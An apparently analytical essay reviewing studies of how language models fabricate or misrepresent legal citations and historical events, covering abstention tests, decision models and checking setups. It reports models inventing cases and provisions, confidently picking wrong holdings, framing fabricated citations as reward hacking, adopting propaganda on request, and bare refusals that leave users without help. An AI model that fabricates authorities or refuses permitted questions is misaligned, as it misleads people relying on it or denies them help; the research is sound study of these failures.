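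The other checking task has a different weakness. Chen and colleagues print an example that opens with the name of a Utah probate case and ends with the question of whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for the same principle. A model needs no information about either decision to detect the mismatch and supply the right name. Mistral-7B, a small model, had the highest score on this task (96.07) but scored only 2.85 on recovering citations. These results are poor evidence that a model could reliably check its own citations.

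### What the Misleading Answer Rate counts

Chen and colleagues also calculated a Misleading Answer Rate, the percentage of low-scoring answers (40 or less out of 100) that name at least one specific case or citation. It covers the two citation-recovery tasks and a third task, in which a model had to identify the case behind an anonymised set of facts. The rate was above 94 per cent for 20 of the 21 models and 89.24 per cent for the other, GPT-5-mini.

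Nothing in the formula depends on whether the named case exists. Chen and colleagues describe a human audit in which reviewers sorted a sample of unmatched citations into four groups:

- authorities that do not exist or that nobody could verify
- garbled references to real authorities
- real authorities that do not answer the question
- real and possibly relevant authorities that the court did not cite

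An answer can count as misleading if all its citations come from the last group, just as it can if they are all invented. Chen and colleagues do not publish the number of citations in each group, so readers cannot tell from their audit what share was fabricated.

An answer can be labelled "misleading" even if every case it names is correct. If the key contains 20 cases and the model names five of them and nothing else, it scores 200 × 5 / 25 = 40, which is low enough for that label. The rate is better understood as a measure of how seldom models decline to answer, because they almost always named something when they failed to recover the court's authorities.

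### How 7 per cent and 97 per cent can describe the same answers

GPT-5.1's rate of about 7 per cent is compatible with the Misleading Answer Rates above 94 per cent because the first is a share of citations and the others are shares of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions, naming ten cases in each of 97 answers and declining to name any in the other three. Of its 970 citations, 64 (about 7 per cent) are to cases that do not exist. The rest are real, but so few of them are in the answer keys that all 100 answers score below 40.

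Liu and colleagues would report 6.6 per cent, because 64 of the 970 citations are invented. Chen and colleagues would report 97 per cent, because 97 of the 100 low-scoring answers name a case, whether or not the case is real.

A third approach is to measure the share of claims that fail. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models legal questions, followed each with two more, and told the models to cite a source for every point that relied on one. An automated judge then sampled up to five cited claims from each answer. A claim failed if any detail of the reference was wrong or if the source did not fully support it. Without web search, the failure rate was 33.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, 44.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

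These rates count wrong page numbers and overstated holdings as well as invented cases, so a rate several times higher than GPT-5.1's does not imply that the newer models invent more cases. Across all their tests, Fan and colleagues found unsupported content far more often than bad references, but they do not give separate figures for law.

| Experiment | Task | What counted | Divided by | Range |
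|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Answer questions about real cases | Wrong answers | Questions with known answers | 58–88% |
| Liu and colleagues | Draft a court document | Nonexistent cases and mismatched names | Citations | 1.23% to about 25% |
| Fan and colleagues | Answer legal questions with sources, without web search | Inexact references and unsupported content | Sampled claims | 25.7–77.3% |
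| Chen and colleagues | Recover a court's authorities or identify a case | Answers naming any case or citation | Low-scoring answers | 89.2–99.8% |

Only the experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to measuring fabricated precedents alone, but its count also includes some real cases cited with the wrong volume or page.

Fan and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 25.7 per cent at the highest setting, even though the number of different authorities it cited rose from 647 to 920. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited more authorities at higher settings, but its failure rate stayed at around 45 per cent. Failure rates tended to rise as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes, since the same wrong citation often reappeared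 in later answers.

### An instruction not to guess

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of telling three fairly small open models not to make up citations. They gave each model 9,798 citation-recovery questions twice, once with the usual prompt and once with an added paragraph. In that paragraph, they told the model not to guess if it was not certain of the exact citation, and instead to say that it could not verify the citation and explain the legal issue without inventing case names.

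| Model | Misleading Answer Rate, usual prompt | With the instruction | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7 |

In each model, the fall exactly matched the rise in the share of answers that declined to name a case. The models did not give more correct citations. An instruction cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks, but it made Llama decline in more than a third of its answers, which suggests that Llama had named some cases out of a habit that a prompt could change. The instruction had little effect on Mistral.

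The experiment cannot show how many correct answers the instruction would make models withhold, because they gave almost none under either prompt. A model that declined at random would have done equally well on this test. To find out whether an instruction makes a model decline the right questions, researchers would also need to ask questions that it can often answer correctly.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the changes, because Chen and colleagues used a different judge model here than in their main experiment. Qwen3-14B had a Misleading Answer Rate of about 97 per cent in the main experiment, though that figure also covered the case-identification task.

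### Precedents and statutes

All these experiments concern the United States. Results from Japan suggest that models are much worse at citing precedents than legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each write essays answering 21 bar exam questions under three different prompts, for a total of 189 essays. A law graduate then checked each mention of a law or precedent and marked it wrong if its name or number did not match a real law or decision, or if it quoted the source in a way that contradicted it.

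The graduate marked 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9 per cent) as wrong, but only 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8 per cent). The exact figures are uncertain because only one person did the checking, but one person's judgement is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The model o3 produced 539 of the 676 wrong mentions across the three prompts, partly because it cited so many laws and precedents. With no examples or statutes in the prompt, it mentioned about 32 laws and precedents per essay and got 34.7 per cent of them wrong. GPT-4o mentioned about five per essay and got 11.7 per cent wrong. Legal experts nevertheless gave o3's essays a higher average mark, 29.8 out of 100 against 16.2 for GPT-4o's.

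Choi and colleagues also added the text of the relevant statutes to a prompt that already contained sample answers. The share of wrong mentions fell from 30.8 to 22.8 per cent for o3 and from 17.6 to 5.1 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. They do not separate laws from precedents in this comparison, so the improvement may be limited to the laws that the models could now copy.

Statutes are easier partly because a guessed article number is likely to exist. A code numbers its articles in order, so almost any number below the last one belongs to an actual article. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows this effect in 5,140 numbered citations of legal rules from 15 models. Of these citations, 53.2 per cent were right, 45.2 per cent pointed to the wrong rule, and only 1.6 per cent pointed to a rule that did not exist. Counting only invented rules would therefore make the models look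 very reliable. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3 per cent right.

The most recent models now rarely invent legislation, at least when asked about Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions taken from Thai court decisions and checked the sections they cited against every dated version of every Thai statute section. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The rate was 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, but it reached about 24 per cent among small open models.

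These figures do not measure how often the same models invent precedents. A model can avoid inventing sections by knowing roughly how long each statute is, but it has no similar way to get a case name, volume and page right. Still, the strong models knew a good deal of Thai law. Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory on the Thai bar exam's marking scheme, so its clean record does not come only from choosing plausible section numbers. Better knowledge should also reduce invented precedents, but the experiments on American case law used older models, all released by the end of 2025.

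## Experiments in which no precedent fits

In *Whiting*, Judge Bush suggested that a lack of authority makes AI more likely to hallucinate. Ordinary legal questions are a poor test of this because researchers can rarely be sure that no suitable case exists. Several have therefore written questions that they know no authority fits. Most of these experiments give the model a short list of authorities and check whether it rejects them all.

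### Two precedents that do not match

In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) had eight models argue trade secret disputes, in which one business accuses another of misusing its confidential information. The researchers described each case only by its "factors", standard facts from a list of 26 that each help one side or the other. Factor F6, for example, helps the plaintiff because it means that the plaintiff took security measures.

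Each model received a current case and two precedents, one won by each side, and had to write three short arguments. The plaintiff cites a precedent because it shares factors with the current case. The defendant points out differences and cites the other precedent, and the plaintiff replies. A program generated the cases, so Zhang and colleagues could make sets in which the current case had no factor in common with either precedent. They give this small example:

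| Case | Winner | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Current case | Undecided | F6 security measures; F22 invasive techniques |
| First precedent | Plaintiff | F1 disclosure in negotiations; F27 disclosure in a public forum |
| Second precedent | Defendant | F16 information open to reverse engineering; F24 information obtainable elsewhere |

Neither side can argue from similarity here. For this situation, the prompt's first instruction, marked "IMPORTANT", was to say that there was no common factor and stop. The sets in the experiment were harder than the example because each case had about 12 factors.

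| Model | Sets in which it stopped (of 30) | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 86.7% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 17 | 56.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0% |

Some models evidently had the rule available and still broke it. In one set, the DeepSeek model's written reasoning began with the rule that it should look for common factors and stop if there were none. The model then falsely argued that factors F6 and F21 were present in both the current case and the first precedent.

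Most of the spurious arguments used real facts. Zhang and colleagues counted a hallucination each time a model attributed to a case a factor it did not have. For every model, the number of hallucinations was about 15 per cent or less of the number of real factors. They conclude that the models' failure to stop when they should have was a bigger problem than inventing facts.

That is broadly right, but their figures also suggest that the lack of a match led to more false statements. The three models that never stopped made between two and four times as many factor errors on the impossible sets as on ordinary ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rate rose from about 3 per cent to nearly 12. A model that names a shared factor when there is none has to attribute a factor to a case that lacks it, so it misrepresents a precedent it was given.

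The prompt may have made the models less likely to decline, because its only worked example was a complete three-part argument. The models are also old by now, as Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in May 2025.

### When the right holding is missing

Demir tested newer models on real American case law in *Commit or Abstain?* The questions come from CaseHOLD, an established test built from court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets giving the cited case's holding. CaseHOLD hides this note and asks the model to pick the correct holding from five options. The four wrong options come from other citations with similar wording.

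Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, chosen at random, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the correct answer. The other 3,644 questions kept the correct holding.

In one of these altered questions, a court declines to introduce a remedy that only looks fairer in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal* (2000). The remaining options include a holding about the Fourth Amendment, one about prison conditions, and the substitute, which compares raising a claim too late with pursuing a remedy too late. The substitute sounds relevant, and all six ordinary generative models in the study chose it.

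Demir reports two error rates. The wrong-pick rate is how often a model picks an option when none is correct. The false-abstention rate is how often it says no option is correct when one is. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always answered "none" would have a wrong-pick rate of zero.

| Model | Type | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
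| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

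Five of the six generative models picked a holding in more than 60 per cent of the questions that had no right answer, even though they were given the option of saying so. They rarely said there was no right answer when there was one. Demir attributes this to their training and to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

The models had probably learned enough about the cases to reject more of the lists. Demir showed them only the cited case's citation, without the surrounding passage, for 406 questions that included the right holding. Gemini chose correctly in 74.4 per cent of them, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. However, replacing all the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by less than six points, so they seem to rely mainly on the passage.

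### Decision models

Four of the ten models are decision models, a new type that is built from a large language model but does not write text. The user supplies a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and trains it so that its probabilities match how often its answers are right.

These probabilities let a user choose how cautious to be. A law firm could treat a question as unanswered whenever the probability of "none" exceeds 20 per cent, and lower that threshold if it wanted fewer wrong citations. A generative model gives only its answer. A user can also ask it for a confidence figure, but in a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91 per cent when it picked a holding even though none was correct.

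Jev had the lowest wrong-pick rate of the ten models, but it was not the best at detecting when the right holding was missing. Given one question with the right holding and one without it, Jev assigns a higher probability to "none" on the one without it about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent for Perplexity's pplx-decider. Jev picked fewer wrong holdings because it answered "none" more readily in general, which is also why it rejected a quarter of the lists that contained the right one.

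Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than both at its own false-abstention rate of 4.2 per cent. When Demir set pplx-decider's threshold to match that rate, it recognised 57.7 per cent of the questions with no correct holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2 per cent. The main advantage of pplx-decider is its price per question, which is about 1/55 of Gemini's.

### Using one model to check another

That price makes it practical to run a decision model as a second opinion on every answer. Demir tested an "agreement gate", which accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option and otherwise sends the question to a person. On 3,720 questions, the gate cut wrong citations, including wrong choices on questions where the right holding was available, from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent.

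The gate raised the rate of unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to look at a question although the right holding was on the list, from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. If one wrong citation does as much harm as *k* unnecessary reviews, the total harm per 100 questions, measured in unnecessary reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 with the gate. The gate is better whenever *k* is more than about 1.1. A wrong citation that reaches a court surely does more harm than that, though Demir knows of no study that has measured *k* for legal research.

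The reviewer's full workload is more than 12.7 per cent of questions, because that figure leaves out questions flagged when no listed holding was right, which Demir counts as correct results. No listed holding was right for about 31 per cent of the questions. Even if all the remaining wrong citations were on those questions, the gate would correctly flag at least 22 per cent of all questions, so a person would review about 35 per cent in total. For Gemini alone the total is about 23 per cent. In everyday use both totals would depend on how often the right authority is missing, which nobody knows.

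### Teaching a small model to say "none"

Many law firms cannot send client documents to an outside service, so Demir also tried to transfer Jev's behaviour to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a firm can run on its own computers. This technique is called distillation. Demir trained one copy on 10,000 questions to reproduce Jev's probabilities, without showing it the right answers, and trained a second copy on the right answers instead. Each training run took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

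| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so 0.504 is a gap of about 50 percentage points. After training on Jev's probabilities, the small model had almost the same error rates as Jev and was better calibrated.

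The untrained model had the lowest wrong-pick rate in the study, but only because it answered "none" to most questions, including most of those that had a right answer. Both kinds of training made it far more useful, although it also picked wrong holdings more often. The copy trained on right answers was better than the copy trained on Jev at telling questions that had a right answer from those that did not (89 against 78 per cent on the paired comparison above). Distillation is therefore a good option for a firm that has no labelled questions, but it reproduces the teacher's caution and mistakes. Demir trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be chance.

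### Stronger models and clearer instructions

The generative models Demir tested were mostly small and cheap, and they ran at the lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning setting. The most expensive, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also had the lowest wrong-pick rate. The vendors' largest models may not pick a holding as often at higher reasoning settings.

Some evidence on this comes from mathematics. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice questions and let models reason step by step before answering. They told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid, and that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. To rule out ignorance as an explanation, Kim and Jung looked at the questions each model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. GPT-5 still picked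 a wrong option in 10.2 per cent of these, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4 per cent.

The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option in 31.2 per cent of the questions it could solve. The rate fell to 9.1 per cent when the prompt also said there might be no valid option. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

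These rates are well below most of Demir's, but the error is easier to avoid in mathematics. A model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed, whereas it cannot calculate what a court held. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option for 42.2 per cent of the questions it had previously solved, compared with 12.8 per cent in mathematics. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the subject may not account for the whole gap.

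### Provisions that do not exist

Users who ask for an authority do not usually supply a list of candidates. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, came closer to this situation by asking models which article of a law contains a given rule. The experiment covered two data-protection laws: the European Union's GDPR (99 articles) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (43 articles). For each law, 18 of the 60 questions were traps, where the right answer was that no such article exists.

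One trap question is which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. That deadline is in the regulations that implement the law, not in the law itself. Other trap questions are about rights that the GDPR grants but the Saudi law does not, such as the right to move one's data to another company. The prompt always allowed the models to answer "no such article" or "unsure", so they never had to guess.

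The three models, all free to use, gave 118 answers to trap questions. They abstained correctly in 89.3 per cent of the answers about the GDPR but in only 50.0 per cent of those about the Saudi law. They cited an article in 48.4 per cent of the Saudi answers. They did worst on traps about rules found only in the regulations, citing an article of the law in six of nine answers. Two of four answers described the content of Article 32, which Saudi Arabia has repealed.

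On ordinary questions, the same models named the right article 94 to 100 per cent of the time for the GDPR but only 7 to 40 per cent of the time for the Saudi law. This fits Mazor's point about memory, since a model that has learned little about a law has little basis for concluding that a rule is missing from it. Answers to the trap questions contained false citations about as often in English (30 per cent) as in Arabic (31 per cent).

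A layperson would find the wrong answers difficult to spot. Some of the Saudi traps concern a right with a well-known article number in the GDPR, such as Article 20 for moving one's data. The models never gave the GDPR number in the 15 answers to these questions, and their false citations used numbers that fit the Saudi law. Alrajeh calls all such answers fabrications, but some cite real articles for rules they do not contain, which makes them misrepresented authorities. Across the benchmark, 91 per cent of the models' false citations came with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent.

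The abstention rates are harder to interpret. Alrajeh gave full credit for any abstention on a trap, so a model that was merely unsure scored the same as one that correctly said there was no such article. A compliance officer would want to know which of the two an answer meant. Daily limits on the free services also kept Alrajeh to 372 of the 720 planned answers, and nine or four answers are too few for a reliable rate.

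### Why a bare refusal is not enough

In all these tests, "none" or its equivalent earns full marks. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice question, but a person with a legal problem usually needs more. Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrate the difference with six questions. For each, they wrote three possible answers: one that applies a general rule, a refusal, and one limited to what the legal sources support.

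In one case, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. The first answer says 30 days, which has no basis because the tenant has not said where they live. The second is a refusal that says only that it cannot give legal advice. The third is a limited answer. It explains that the deadline depends on the place, the lease and the date of notice, offers to describe the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks for the missing facts. Taranukhin and Shwartz judged whether each answer was the right kind of response. All six refusals failed and all six limited answers passed.

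A refusal can also leave a false belief in place. In another question, the user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when in fact she joined the majority. A model that declines to discuss the case without a citation has said nothing false, but the user still thinks she dissented. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want a system to decline only the specific conclusion it cannot support. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training data that similarly ranks a supported answer above a refusal.

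By this standard, the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' prompt was too blunt. In their small example, the plaintiff's lawyer would want to know that neither precedent matches, but also that the security measures and the invasive techniques both help the plaintiff. One of GPT-4o's responses came close to providing the second part, since it listed real strengths of the current case, but it counted as a failure because the model had not stopped as instructed.

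One objection is that longer answers have more room for mistakes, which people without lawyers will struggle to notice. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept this danger, and propose that an answer should score zero if it presents an unsupported deadline in a high-risk matter as settled law. They also cite a finding that low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, so a refusal may leave many users with nothing. This is a good argument for the standard, but their six questions do not test whether models can meet it, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote both the answers and the labels themselves.

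### Picking a wrong answer and inventing one

Demir's wrong-pick rates are not estimates of how often the same models would invent a case if a user demanded one. A model that picks the wrong holding from a list has attached a real holding to the wrong citation, which is closer to the misrepresented authorities in Charlotin's database than to the fictitious cases in *Mata*. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found far more wrong citations than invented ones in open answers, and even the model that invented most did so in only 5.8 per cent of its citations.

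*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is closer to such a demand because the models it tested wrote open answers, and some of its questions had no correct citation. Across all its legal questions, the fabrication rate was about 18 per cent with a neutral prompt and about 54 per cent with a prompt that cued the model to cite. The 18 per cent figure is probably too low, since the study did not count unverifiable citations as fabricated, and these were much more common in law than in academic subjects.

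A visible "none" option also makes abstaining easier than it is in ordinary conversation. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) removed the answers to some reading-comprehension questions and tested models in two formats. In one, each question had its own list of options that included "none of these". In the other, five questions shared one long list, and only the instructions mentioned that a question might have no answer. Qwen3-32B answered 52 per cent of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 99 per cent in the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 10 to 17 per cent. The shared list was harder in other ways, so the missing option may not explain the whole difference. But a user who types "name one time this happened" offers no such option, so Demir's rates may be too favourable.

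Models' performance also depends on why no option fits. Demir's substitute holdings come from unrelated cases, and a careful reader can often see that they do not fit. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) used 153 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which the state had violated none of the ten articles listed. Jev chose "none of the above" in 37 per cent of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17 per cent and Liquid AI's d1 in 7 per cent. When Munot gave the same models random wrong options from two non-legal tests, they chose "none of the above" 93 to 100 per cent of the time. The human rights cases are harder because someone had complained of a violation in each of them. At least one article therefore usually looks relevant, so a model has to judge the complaint itself before it can reject the list.

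A precedent can also be unusable because a later court overruled it or because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction. Sometimes the relevant authority exists but the search program did not find it. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested that situation with fire-safety regulations and found that models given incomplete material often produced unsupported answers when they should have abstained.

A list of five holdings differs from all of these because the model can read the whole list. It needs no outside search to be sure that none of the five is right. In Demir's questions, a true holding also exists but is missing from the list. A user who asks whether any court has ever ruled a certain way is asking about every decision on record, which a closed-book model cannot check.

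## Tests of claims about historical events

Invented historical events are harder to check than invented cases because history has no equivalent of the Federal Reporter. A reader can confirm in minutes that "Varghese" is fabricated by looking up its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, and finding another case there. A claim that the bakers of some town went on strike in 1843 has no citation number to look up. If no book or database mentions the strike, it may never have happened, or the only newspaper that covered it may not have been scanned.

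Researchers also need to know whether an event took place before they can mark a model's answer about it. Some have therefore asked about impossible events. Others have made up names and checked that nobody had used them, or have kept to events that historians have documented well. These choices affect how the results can be interpreted.

### Meetings between people who never overlapped

The New York Times' *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (2023) reported that ChatGPT, when asked how James Joyce and Vladimir Lenin first met, described a meeting in Zurich that nobody has ever confirmed.

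Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) expanded on that example with a larger test in *HALOGEN*. They listed 400 notable people, picked 1,500 pairs whose lifetimes did not overlap, and asked 14 models about each pair's "famous meeting". One prompt paired Friedrich Nietzsche with the engineer James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. A response counted as correct if it denied the meeting or declined to describe it.

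Another of HALOGEN's nine tasks more closely resembles a demand for supporting sources. Ravichander and colleagues collected 1,780 false or misleading claims, such as "Chloroquine can cure coronavirus", and asked the models for academic references supporting each one. They then searched for every reference's title in Semantic Scholar, a large index of academic papers.

| Model | Described an impossible meeting | Gave references for a false claim | References not found |
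|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 67% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 73% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27% | 80% | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35% | 77% | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 66% | 95% | 75% |
| Alpaca 7B | 87% | 3% | 72% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of prompts. The last is the average share of untraceable titles in the answers that gave references. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

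Four of the 14 models never described an impossible meeting, yet they supplied references for 48 to 82 per cent of the false claims. A model can reject an impossible meeting if it knows when the two people lived, but no single fact rules out the existence of a paper. This also makes the meeting test easier than the incident that inspired it, because Joyce and Lenin did live in Zurich at the same time. A model with a perfect score could still invent a meeting that the dates allow.

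Llama 2 70B classified each answer by whether it confirmed the meeting, and its classifications agreed with a human check on 83 per cent of a sample of 100. This scoring is accurate enough to separate GPT-4 from Alpaca, but too rough to rank models a few points apart.

In the reference task, Ravichander and colleagues counted any list of references as a failure, even though some papers from early 2020 did report that chloroquine helped COVID-19 patients. A good answer could name one of these papers and explain that larger trials later found no benefit, but the prompt told the model to list references "without additional information". The check also covered only titles, so a real paper that does not support the claim would pass. Ravichander and colleagues left such misrepresentation to later work.

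To find out where the false meetings came from, they also took 100 examples from each of three models that had described many of them, and searched collections of training text for documents that named both people. They rarely found any, so the models had probably not repeated stories from their training data. The result is firmest for OLMo, because its developers have published its training data. Meta has not done this for the two Llama models.

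### Battles that nobody fought

A test with less famous names better shows what happens when a model has no dates to rely on. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) cut up the names of real events and recombined the pieces, joining "Battle for" and "Wagner", for example, to make "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. This left some 60,000 made-up terms and names, including 1,168 historical events.

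They then asked models whether each event was real, what it was about, and when and where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer treated the event as real. The figures below are the percentages of answers about historical events that did.

| Model | Is it real? | What was it about? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
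| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 45.5 | 27.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.7 | 90.2 | 81.1 | 87.1 |

Five of the six models did best when the question left open whether the event had happened, while Llama 3.1 did best on questions about dates. Results varied even more between models than between questions. Gemma 3 is newer and bigger than Gemma 2 but accepted far more of the invented events.

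These are all small models. Jung and Gonen also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, on 1,200 made-up names of events, creative works and places, 100 of which were for historical events. Gemini accepted 29 per cent of the names as real when asked directly and supplied a location for 36 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 supplied a location for 36 per cent of these names, while the 8-billion version did so for 4 per cent.

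The method can underestimate or overestimate hallucination. Some names, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", are so garbled that a model might reject them on grammar alone. Others resemble real events. Union troops attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863, and a model that described this attack when asked about the "Battle for Wagner" would have made a reasonable guess, but the judge might mark it as a hallucination. The absence of an exact phrase from a collection of text, however large, does not prove that no such event took place.

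The models that most often declined to describe invented events also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their good record comes from general caution. Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.76 between abstention rates on made-up names and on rare real names, compared with 0.32 between made-up names and common real names. Models seem to have trouble telling obscure events from nonexistent ones, which makes it hard to get a truthful "no such event" from them, as with the Saudi data-protection law.

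A model can decline a request and still invent something in the same answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that declined, across all their categories, and found that 23 also made specific claims about something related. In 11 of those 23, the claims were false or described something that did not exist. A model may therefore tell a user that the battle they asked for never happened, then describe a different invented battle.

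### Known falsehoods and new ones

A model can also get history wrong by repeating an existing falsehood. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. They wrote two short accounts of each event, one based on mainstream scholarship and the other on a distortion promoted by a government or political movement. In the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

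The researchers turned each event into 11 writing tasks, including a fact check, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Five models completed these 5,500 tasks. In another round, the researchers explicitly told the models to adopt the false version. Three other models then voted on whether each response was closer to the scholarly account.

| Model | Not closer to the scholarly account, neutral prompt | Told to adopt the false version |
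|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, the models did best on fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. They did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, whose short or rhetorical formats leave less room for awkward facts.

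Ortu and colleagues call the results in the last column a "systemic robustness failure". The models did comply, but someone who requests propaganda usually knows what they are getting, and the people it may deceive are its readers. A person who sincerely asks for a precedent is in a different position, and the neutral column is better evidence of what they would receive.

Even in that column, few answers stated the distortion as fact. The judges scored the failures from 1, for stating it as fact, to 4, for a mostly accurate account. Only 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of the scores were 1, equivalent to roughly 0.1 per cent of all GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers and 1.3 per cent of Mistral's. The most common fault was leaving out or softening the worst facts. No professional historian helped to write the accounts, but the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters on 86 per cent of a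 small sample.

Ortu and colleagues conclude that models rarely produce completely fabricated claims in response to neutral prompts. However, their scale runs from a true account to one particular false account that already exists, so it does not measure whether a model has made up an event.

In one of their own examples, a prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model described a dam that burst on the "Nyadverka River" on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. This is a fabricated precedent, since it matches neither the scholarly account nor the Soviet one.

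A historian would deal with the two errors differently. The Soviet denial has authors, dates and published rebuttals, so anyone who looks it up will probably find the correction too. A search for the dam burst finds nothing, and the reader has to decide what the lack of results means. A model that repeats official denials needs to weigh its sources better, whereas the model that wrote the museum label needed either to recall Kyshtym or to admit that it could not identify the accident.

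### Asking whether something has ever happened

No benchmark seems to test how models respond to the demand "name one time this happened" for historical events. HALOGEN and PhantomBench supply the event and measure whether the model accepts it, whereas a person who demands a precedent supplies only a description and leaves the model to choose the event, as the museum-label prompt did.

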